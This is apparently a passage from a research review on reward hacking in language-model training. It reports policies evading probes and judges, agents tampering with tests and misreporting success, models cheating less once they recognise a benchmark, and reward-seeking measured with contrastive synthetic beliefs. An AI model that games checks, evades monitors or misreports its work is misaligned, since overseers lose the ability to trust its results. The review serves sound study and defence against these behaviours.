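Honest work has a higher expected reward than hacking whenever the detector's accuracy is above 1 − s/2, where s is the success rate of an honest attempt. On problems the policy solves 80% of the time, 60% accuracy would be enough. This fits the study's results, which also showed that including easier problems in training reduced hacking with or without a detector.

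The calculation assumes that every hack has the same chance of being caught. A probe or judge that catches 90% of hacks on average may miss one kind every time. That kind earns the full 3.5, and training makes it more common. Random errors have no such pattern for training to reinforce, much as random mistakes in an answer key did little harm in the mathematics experiments.

### What the policy learns from a detector

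Wong and colleagues saw the policy adapt to the probe in two ways. It first found hacks that the probe had never detected. Later, after hacking was already common, its internal activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. The second change is more worrying because other tools that read a model's activations may also stop working, and nothing in the text would reveal it. Earlier research had produced this shift by training directly against the probe's internal calculations, but in this case an ordinary penalty was enough to cause it.

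The policy learned to make its hacks look innocent to the judge. An explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks in runs without a detector, compared with 29% in runs with the judge. Reports of apparently successful tests also became more common with the judge. Stronger judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before its verdict helped one model and made another worse.

A probe trained on answers from three runs that had hacked did better than the general probe. When the researchers repeated those three runs with penalties based on the new probe, none hacked, and the activations did not shift. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the problems. But in these runs the activations shifted about as much as they had with the general probe, so the policy was learning to evade the detector even while hacking stayed suppressed.

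Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed more hacking but also led to more evasion of the detector, because its verdict began to dominate the reward. When Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks, medical conversations and biographies, some of the improved detectors held the rate of hacking to that of the untrained model.

Hu and colleagues' method, GRAFT, is meant to avoid teaching the model to evade the detector. Detected hacks keep their reward, so evading the detector brings no extra reward. Training stores what the model learns from these hacks in a separate set of parameters, which the developer later deletes. In small models with simple detectors, deleting these parameters also removed hacks that the detectors could not recognize, and the models still learned the intended task.

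### Demonstrations as a second signal

Designing a detector requires some idea of what cheating looks like. Damani and colleagues instead give the policy examples of how the task is normally done. Their method, VARL, trains a classifier to tell these demonstrations from the policy's own answers. As with their gated bug fixes, an answer must pass the tests to earn the classifier's score, which is the estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration.

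In the Countdown-Code experiment, the policy must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It receives a blank solution file and a test file, and must return both with the test file unchanged. During training, the returned solution is run against the returned test file, so the policy can pass by altering the tests. The researchers measured true accuracy by running the solution against the original test file.

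The study's bug-fixing experiments used fixes written by people, but here the demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them cheated. Every policy in the comparison started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to imitate these demonstrations. Further training on the test result alone led to cheating more than 96% of the time. Penalties for drifting from the starting model did not help, possibly because a cheating answer reuses many of the words and patterns of an honest one. Damani and colleagues report that VARL reduced the hack rate to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with training on the original test file.

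Why did the cheating demonstrations do so little harm? Suppose that half of the policy's passing answers cheat, compared with 10% of the demonstrations. A classifier that could recognize cheating and nothing else would estimate the probability that a cheating answer is a demonstration as

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17

For an honest answer, the estimate would be 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. Even if only 60% of honest attempts pass, they earn 0.39 on average, more than twice as much as cheating. Each cheat also earns less as the policy cheats more. Consistent with this, cheating rose briefly around step 30 of training and then fell back to almost zero, which Damani and colleagues attribute to the classifier learning to recognize it.

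The same arithmetic does not explain why cheating fell as far as 1%. If 10% of passing answers cheated, as in the demonstrations, cheating and honest answers would both earn 0.5 when they passed. Cheating would earn more on average, because honest attempts sometimes fail. The classifier must have used other clues, perhaps differences between the policy's cheats and o4-mini's. A policy that learned to cheat as the demonstrations do might earn more, and the researchers do not claim that the method will always work.

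Multiplying the classifier's score by the test result mattered in this experiment. When the two were added instead, a policy could still collect the points for passing after the classifier had recognized that it had cheated. In bug fixing, where the policy could not alter the tests, adding and multiplying worked about equally well.

### How often current models cheat

By late 2026 the best models cheated much less than others on at least one independent test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record that the AI safety company launched in December, includes results for 20 models on ordinary tasks that offer a chance to cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the design as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The figures for the Claude models and Grok in this table come from the Ukrainian news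 site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which reported on the same test:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
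| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. In July 2026, all five leading models that the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 somewhat older models on multi-step tasks and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. That version cheated much more often than DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without the same reinforcement learning.

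A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a quick and tentative experiment in an environment designed to tempt agents into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Across a larger set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan gave the two models the same score. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap.

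Records of real work avoid part of this problem. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent deleted a test it could not convert, then announced that it had converted the whole set. Developers have more of this data than anyone else. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation, and GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a sign of progress, but OpenAI produced both the flags and the model.

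### Behaving well because of the grader

A model that seldom cheats may have learned to do the task as intended, or it may have learned to do whatever it expects a grader to reward, which includes behaving honestly when it thinks the grader wants honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to separate these possibilities in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They call the second reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a policy can repeat a learned trick without taking account of the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well.

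Simply telling a model what the grader wants is not a reliable test, because the model may not believe it. The researchers instead trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. Both sets concern a harmless choice of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a compact one-line expression. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards the compact form and the user prefers loops. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

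grader gap = rate of compact code when the grader rewards it − rate when the user prefers it

If the first copy uses the compact form 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the user would have a negative gap. The conflict between the two preferences matters because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that the user shared it.

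Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-only training run, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap stayed near zero. To check the method, they tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in Kimi K2.5 after similar training.

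The same dependence appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without the tool. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended strongly on whether its documents had described a grader that rewarded honesty or one that rewarded finishing the task. The early version's behaviour depended much less on this.

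These results concern how a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs, not how often it thinks about its grader. OpenAI has observed such thinking directly. By the end of capability training, a model's written reasoning about oversight could be so elaborate that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model believed it was being tested. A model might also correctly recognize a test of whether it would refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewarded obedience.

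None of this contradicts Gray Swan's low figures for OpenAI's newest models, which are several generations later than o3 and have had safety training. But a reward-seeking model that expected graders to penalize cheating could produce the same figures. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend testing for reward-seeking during training, because such a model can behave as well under a grader as one that does the task for the intended reasons.

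## Agents and puzzles whose check covers only part of the task

An agent that cannot reach its tests can still pass them with a wrong result if the tests cover too little of the task. In one task from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the agent must request payment from coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. A correct run sends three requests. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited this run to send the last request twice, and AppWorld's tests still passed it. The tests match each request to a coworker and an amount but don't count the requests.

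Abrich repeated the last action in correct runs of 48 AppWorld tasks and confirmed six cases in which the tests accepted a duplicate. Adding a rule about the number of new records caught all six without failing any correct run. In WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks, when the checking program ran once, after the agent had submitted a form, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had also filled in a field that was not part of the task. Neither benchmark passed a wrong result when Abrich left work out or changed a value. But Abrich designed the edits after reading the checking code, so the counts do not indicate how often agents make such mistakes.

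*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures a related gap in office work, where an agent can reach its goal while doing something the user never authorized. Having agents ask for confirmation cut these violations by 52–71% for three models but lowered goal completion by 13–17 points. A reward based only on reaching the goal would reflect the drop in completion but not the avoided violations.

Three published training methods use a task set that includes the dinner task. A run that repeats the request earns the same reward as the correct run, so training would neither stop a policy from repeating requests nor push it to start. A gap in a check is more dangerous when exploiting it earns more reward, on average, than attempting the task properly.

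### Random and systematic errors

Researchers disagree about how much harm a faulty check does. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts. In one, training tolerates wrongly accepted answers, and any hacking comes from the starting model. In the other, training amplifies the hacking. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies and conclude that most of the apparent contradictions arise because the studies examined different kinds of error.

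An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if its probability also depends on another feature of the answer, such as a particular word or layout. Training can teach a policy to produce or avoid features that trigger systematic errors, but random errors have no such features for it to learn.

Suppose a check accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, at random. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the advantage of being right is

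1 − a − b

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a right answer still earns 0.7 more than a wrong one on average, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly. If a and b add up to more than 1, training moves in the wrong direction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance depends on the model.

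*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found a similar tolerance on short Python problems. Reversing all the test results for a random 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point on average, though the margin of error includes a loss of almost three. Errors applied to individual answers rather than whole groups seemed to do more harm. The researchers note that these experiments did not cover persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted the results, the policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests.

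In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic errors in a program that checked sums of decimal numbers. One version also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with that word but still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Another version accepted any answer containing "python", and the policy learned to write something resembling code and invent its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with the "Certainly" version, 0.6% with the "python" version and 85.6% with an accurate check.

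Training stalled when the check accepted answers within a margin on either side of the correct number. Accepting only the upper or only the lower half of that range did more harm, even though it lowered the check's error rate, probably because the policy learned to miss consistently in one direction.

Wrongly rejecting answers did less damage. When the program rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic. The other policy, an Olmo model, still wrote in English but added repetitive words that confused the program's language detector.

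Egashira and colleagues also tried switching to an accurate check at regular intervals. Using it on every tenth step mostly prevented stalling, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

The researchers planted these flaws on purpose, whereas developers usually introduce flaws by taking shortcuts when they build a check.

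### An exact reward for an agent's reasons

Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found audits of the checks used for agents but no studies that trained on those checks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) comes close by training a policy to explain decisions about what an agent may do. An agent with access to email or databases often works behind a gate, a list of rules that allows or blocks each action. The policy receives a request, the rules and the gate's decision, which it explains in two to four sentences.

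A request has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. These features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to calculate the decision for each one. To find which features caused a particular decision, the program holds some features fixed and tries every possible value of the others. If the decision never changes, the fixed features are sufficient to explain it. The program tests all 1,024 subsets of the ten features and keeps the minimal reasons, which are the sufficient sets in which every feature is needed.

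A smaller gate has four features (destination, content, role and tool), each with two possible values. The gate blocks personal data sent to a public address and allows everything else. If an intern emails personal data to a public address, the minimal reason for blocking it is the destination and the content together. The role and the tool make no difference.

The exact reward compares the features that an explanation cites with these minimal reasons. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to any minimal reason. Recall R is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers, using whichever reason it covers best. The reward is

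2PR / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites the destination and the content earns 1. One that cites all four features has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it earns 0.67.

### Seven ways to degrade the check

Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven worse versions of this check, which they call verifiers, each corrupting one stage of the calculation. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on each version for 150 steps and used the exact reward only to measure the result. The model scored 0.731 on new gates before training. Two other runs, trained on the exact reward, reached 0.838 and 0.905.

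| Verifier | Stage corrupted | Flaw | Average error before training | Exact reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Scoring rule | Checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Scoring rule | Checks whether the cited features fix the decision, however many are irrelevant | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Scoring rule | Has no penalty for irrelevant features | +0.052 | 0.692 |
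| Extraction noise, 15% | Reading the text | Randomly misreads whether the text cites each feature | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse taxonomy | Feature categories | Cannot distinguish similar features | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale policy | The gate's rules | Lacks one rule | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Reading the text | Uses a language model to identify the cited features | −0.067 | 0.865 |

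The researchers measured each verifier's average error by having it score a prepared set of explanations. Some were faithful, some were incomplete, some cited every feature, and some cited only irrelevant ones. A verifier is optimistic if its scores are higher than the exact reward on average, and pessimistic if they are lower.

The small gate shows why optimism can make padding pay:

| Features cited | Exact reward | Sufficiency | Recall-only | Outcome-only |
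|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Destination and content | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| All four | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Role and tool | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a policy cites only relevant features, naming both 70% of the time and just the destination otherwise. Under the sufficiency verifier, it averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, while padding the citation to include all four features always earns 1. Under the exact reward, the selective policy averages 0.90 and padding earns 0.67. Padding is also easy, because listing everything in the request requires no understanding of the rules.

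### Which verifiers the policy hacked

The policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features under both the sufficiency and the recall-only verifiers. In one sufficiency run, the verifier's score on new gates reached 0.940 while the exact reward fell to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, but fell under the exact reward. One explanation late in training cited eight features when only three were relevant, and scored 1.00 under the verifier and 0.55 under the exact reward. The explanations became slightly shorter during training, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the padding.

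Outcome-only reward failed because it gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. The prompt already contains the decision, so nearly every explanation states it correctly and gets full marks, and so 137 of the 150 training steps produced no update. The explanations were about as good after training as before. In a later replication, one outcome-only run finished 0.094 below the run trained on the exact reward, as large a loss as padding caused there. The verifier's score did not reflect this loss because it stayed at its maximum.

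Random misreading did about as much harm as padding in the original runs. The 15% error rate applied to each of ten features, so the verifier misread at least one feature in about 80% of explanations. A developer would find this damage easier to notice, because the noisy verifier's scores were low, while the sufficiency verifier's were almost perfect. In the replication, the same noise caused a drop of only 0.012 to 0.018, compared with 0.083 to 0.093 for the sufficiency verifier.

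The other three verifiers did little or no harm. The verifier with a missing rule often gave the wrong score, but it mostly ranked explanations correctly, and training depends on the ranking. The language-model judge did well, but its job was much narrower than that of the judges in earlier experiments. It only identified the features the text cited, and a program calculated the score. The researchers trained with it only once.

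The researchers repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and various training settings. The sufficiency verifier lowered the exact reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The evidence that padding occurs is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much damage it does.

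### From invented gates to real ones

Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether the habit carried over by converting 14 publicly available sets of access rules into the same form. The padding policy still cited nearly everything on five of the sets they had kept out of training. Its recall was 0.965, compared with 0.800 for the original model. Its precision was 0.702, among the lowest.

Yet its overall score of 0.779 was the highest of any model tested. The original model scored 0.728, and the two trained on the exact reward scored 0.740 and 0.745, though the margins of error overlap. Some of the real gates have only three features, so listing them all reduces precision only a little. If two of the three features matter, citing all three scores 0.80, while citing only one of the two relevant features scores 0.67. The oracle identifies exactly which features matter, but the designer still chooses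 how heavily to penalize irrelevant ones.

Training on the real rules revealed little because the original model already scored 0.759 on them, and even the exact reward produced no update on 85 of 150 steps. None of the degraded verifiers caused a measurable loss.

### Puzzles that a list of names can solve

The sufficiency verifier checked whether an explanation covered the decision, not whether it was a good one. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar gap in logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains, their cars and the direction each train travels. The task is to find a general rule that explains the directions.

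Consider this puzzle:

| Train | Cars | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | Red, blue | East |
| train1 | Red, green | East |
| train2 | Blue | West |
| train3 | Green | West |

One good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. Another answer, "train0 and train1 go east," gives the right direction for all four trains but states no rule. Extensional verification accepts both because it checks only whether the answer gives the right directions for the listed trains.

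Isomorphic verification renames the trains and cars but changes nothing else. For example, train0 might become train7 and train1 might become train5. The rule about red cars still works, but the list of names fails because the puzzle no longer contains train0 or train1.

Renaming does not prove that a rule is the intended one. In this puzzle, "a train goes east if it has two cars" also passes both checks. Telling it apart from the rule about red cars would take another train, such as one with a single red car. The second check removes one easy way to pass, and it needs no judge or extra data.

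Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with extensional verification as its reward and the other with isomorphic verification. In the first run, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero. The experiment used a single type of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the check used as the reward.

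Released models also listed names. GPT-5 nano did this on 184 of the 250 puzzles in the hardest category, and GPT-5 mini, at its highest reasoning effort, did it on 59. The full GPT-5 did it only once. Across all difficulties, GPT-5 mini's total rose from zero at low effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Some answers disguised the list, for instance by stating that a train goes east if it has any of several cars and then listing the cars by name.

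None of the models without this kind of reinforcement learning, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, listed names. But the researchers had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models, and two Olmo models trained on verifiable rewards did not list names either. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo model produced no such answers, while a later version with longer reinforcement learning produced 13, which is better evidence that the training contributed.

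### Following the letter of an instruction

Unlike a puzzle with a rule to find, many requests have no single right answer. Developers can still check some instructions about form, such as a word limit or a required symbol. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied training in which the reward depends only on such constraints.

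One user asked what a piece of code does and added that the response should not repeat any word more than five times. The trained policy replied "config", which passed the check. Another user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The policy's answer passed even though it listed the four words with the right symbols and defined none of them.

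The researchers trained five model configurations with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their results on IFBench, a benchmark of such instructions, were on average:

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Constraint check only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Constraint check with CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Quality fell by 2.05 points on requests where the policy had learned to pass the check, and by 1.26 points even where the original model had already passed. The exact size of the decline is uncertain because a language model graded the quality, but judging an answer such as "config" doesn't take an expert. The researchers' remedy is CALIF.

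The same pattern appeared in publicly released Olmo 3 models. In all three pairs compared, the version trained with reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. That training also covered other tasks, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause. Larger models can fail this way too. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 for quality. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the requirement but scored 2.00.

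Yoon and colleagues looked for a second signal that did not require a judge. They reasoned that a real answer should be fairly likely under the original model given the request without the constraint, whereas "config" is an improbable explanation of a piece of code. They first added a bonus that grew with this likelihood, but the smallest policy exploited it by repeating predictable phrases. Its answers more than tripled in length, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

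CALIF instead gives a fixed bonus to answers whose likelihood falls within a certain range. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it, and the likelihoods of these two answers set the lower and upper limits. An answer below the range can still receive the ordinary reward for satisfying constraints, but one above it receives nothing. For the smallest model, removing the lower limit reduced quality to 2.16, and removing the upper limit reduced it to 3.51.

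The original model stays fixed, so the policy cannot alter it, but it has no outside information about whether an answer is true. CALIF prevented the policy from abandoning the request but lost more than half the gain in satisfied constraints. It also did better than the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on broader instruction-following tests, while training on the constraint check alone did better in only 14.

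The researchers also tried giving the bonus for a high quality score from a larger language model. In the two configurations they tested, the resulting answers scored higher on quality than CALIF's but satisfied fewer constraints. The larger model used the same grading instructions as the final evaluation, which gave this method an advantage on quality.

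## What predicts whether a flaw in the feedback will be exploited

Policies exploited some of the flaws in these experiments but not others. AppWorld's tests accept repeated payment requests, but a policy gains nothing extra by repeating them. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, leaving one rule out of the verifier did little harm to the policy's explanations. A developer who knows of several flaws would want to predict which one a policy will exploit before paying for a training run. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tries to do this for judges that grade mathematics.

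### Exposure

The judges in this study see a reference answer and decide whether the policy's answer matches it. Some of them also accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. The researchers assembled 14 kinds of such answers, which they call patterns. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they define

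exposure = answers per training step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern. The false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, exposure is the number of rewards that the pattern can expect to collect in each step at the start of training. Two of the study's runs show how the factors trade off:

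| Run | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claims authority ("my advanced algorithms") | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| A | Claims that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |
| B | Claims that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 |
| B | Imitates a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 |

In run A, the policy first exploited the claim of authority, although the judge accepted the other pattern more readily. In run B, it first exploited the claim about theorems, although it had initially written the imitation system message more often.

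### The seeding experiment

The untrained model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote these patterns, which appeared in 19 of about 175,000 answers. The researchers raised its propensity to write them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by patterns. Each pattern had a dose of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They prepared three starting policies and rotated the doses so that every pattern had each dose once. This made the dose unrelated to how readily a judge accepted the pattern.

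Each policy then trained for 300 steps with a judge's verdict as its only reward, while a hidden program compared its answers with the answer key. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that fit the pattern and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs, which covered seven judges.

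| Predictor | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | Separation of exploited from unexploited patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy | – | 0.379 |

For the 24 runs with the four main judges, the last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern ranks above a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing would score 0.5. The false-positive rate alone does nearly as well as exposure on this measure, but exposure is much better at predicting which of several accepted patterns the policy will exploit first.

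A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was worse than guessing at predicting whether policies would exploit it. One judge, fine-tuned to verify answers, was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was only 93.3% accurate, and a policy exploited it in one run. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems and the original on 13%, a difference that a test on ordinary answers cannot reveal. Larger judges are not necessarily safe either. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model and the largest judge in the study, rejected nearly every pattern but accepted "{" on 85% of problems.

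Exposure also predicted timing. Exploitation began after roughly 280 steps divided by the exposure, so doubling the exposure about halved the wait.

### Forecasts recorded before training

Seeded patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would let through by accident. The researchers therefore trained six more policies with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their forecasts before training. Runs A and B are two of these six. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six runs. Exploitation always began within the forecast range of steps but earlier than the central estimate. In run A, it began at step 60, and the estimate was step 82.

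These were fairly clear cases, because the researchers trained a policy only if its leading pattern had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the runner-up. They dropped one pair of patterns because the forecast was too close to call.

Four other runs included a rule that rejected one pattern, as if a developer had patched a single flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run, the policy began exploiting a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had begun exploiting the first.

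Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, a second pattern emerged later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Wang and colleagues likewise distinguish how soon a policy discovers a bias from how strongly it then exploits that bias.

The study used one small policy, integer answers, and patterns that other researchers had already published. A larger policy might find a pattern nobody has listed, and researchers cannot calculate exposure for an unlisted pattern.

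### Why hard problems invite exploitation

In the main runs, the policy exploited flaws only on hard problems. The starting policy solved about 17% of these, compared with 76% of the easy ones. Twelve pairs of runs used the same judge and starting policy and differed only in the set of problems. In seven of these pairs, the policy exploited a flaw on the hard set but not on the easy one.

The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, so the difference probably came from what an accepted pattern was worth. In a group of eight answers, GRPO gives an accepted answer an advantage of

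√(7(1 − a) / 8a)

where a is the share of the group that the judge accepts. The advantage is 1.87 if a is 20%, as on the hard problems, and 0.70 if a is 64%, as on the easy ones. A "{" that slips through among seven failures gets a large push, while one among several correct answers gets a small one.

The researchers combined all these factors in a further score:

propensity × (f − a) / √(a(1 − a))

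Here f is the pattern's false-positive rate, and a is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. For a pattern with f = 0.61, the part after the propensity is 1.03 when a = 0.20 and −0.06 when a = 0.64. The negative value means that on the easy problems, a policy that switched to this pattern would be accepted slightly less often than before. The score separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did (0.993). It also explains why the forecast failed in one of the patched runs. The expected pattern had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge already accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so the pattern offered almost no gain.

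The hard and easy sets also came partly from different collections of problems, so difficulty may not account for the whole effect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied difficulty more directly, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Most of the five models it tested cheated more as the games became harder. The models were not being trained, so this result shows how willing they were to cheat, not what a reward would reinforce. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models and found reward hacking in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, compared with 2.9% of attempts at narrowly specified ones.

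Harder tasks can also make cheating less likely. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that had learned to hack did so less often on LeetCode problems than on HumanEval, an easier set of programming exercises, and attributes this to hacks also being harder to carry out on harder problems. The likelihood of exploitation therefore depends on how hard it is to succeed honestly compared with cheating.

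### When cheating takes over a coding run

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* reports that a model's initial tendency to cheat and how hard it is to earn reward both affect when hacking emerges in CATCH, a testbed that plants loopholes in coding tasks.

Training settings also affect how soon a policy starts to exploit a flaw. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on LeetCode problems. Most of the runs had a replaceable test function like the one Wong and colleagues studied. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the policy's answers cheat. Policies that cheated more before training sometimes took longer to reach onset. The same starting policy also reached onset at very different times, depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each one.

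Exploitation began earlier when the policy had more attempts per problem, probably because it had more chances to find the cheat by chance. It also began earlier when training started with easy problems, a common practice, than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the cheats. These findings are consistent with the results on exposure, which compared patterns under fixed training settings.

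A second loophole shows why a raw count of accepted errors can mislead. A program earned full reward if it passed the example tests printed in the prompt. At first, many programs passed with a faulty but genuine attempt and far fewer simply listed the expected outputs, but listing the outputs later became dominant. That method works on any problem with visible examples, while a faulty program that happens to pass presumably teaches the policy nothing it can use on the next problem.

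A similar difference may explain why EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports trouble getting Qwen 3 models to learn hacking at all. That environment had about 750 problems and 26 types of exploit, and the research group suspects that Qwen 3 models that learn to cheat on one problem do not readily cheat on others. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, one exploit worked on every problem, and a Qwen 3 model found it within about 100 steps.

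SimHack itself is a simulator. For each problem it tracks the probability that the policy solves it, cheats or fails in some other way. It learns from ten runs of a small model how an outcome on one problem shifts these probabilities on the others. For eight sets of training conditions with a larger model, its forecast of the median onset was off by 11% on average. An estimate from five real runs under the same conditions was off by 24%. (Both methods had zero error on one of the eight, probably because cheating never took over there.)

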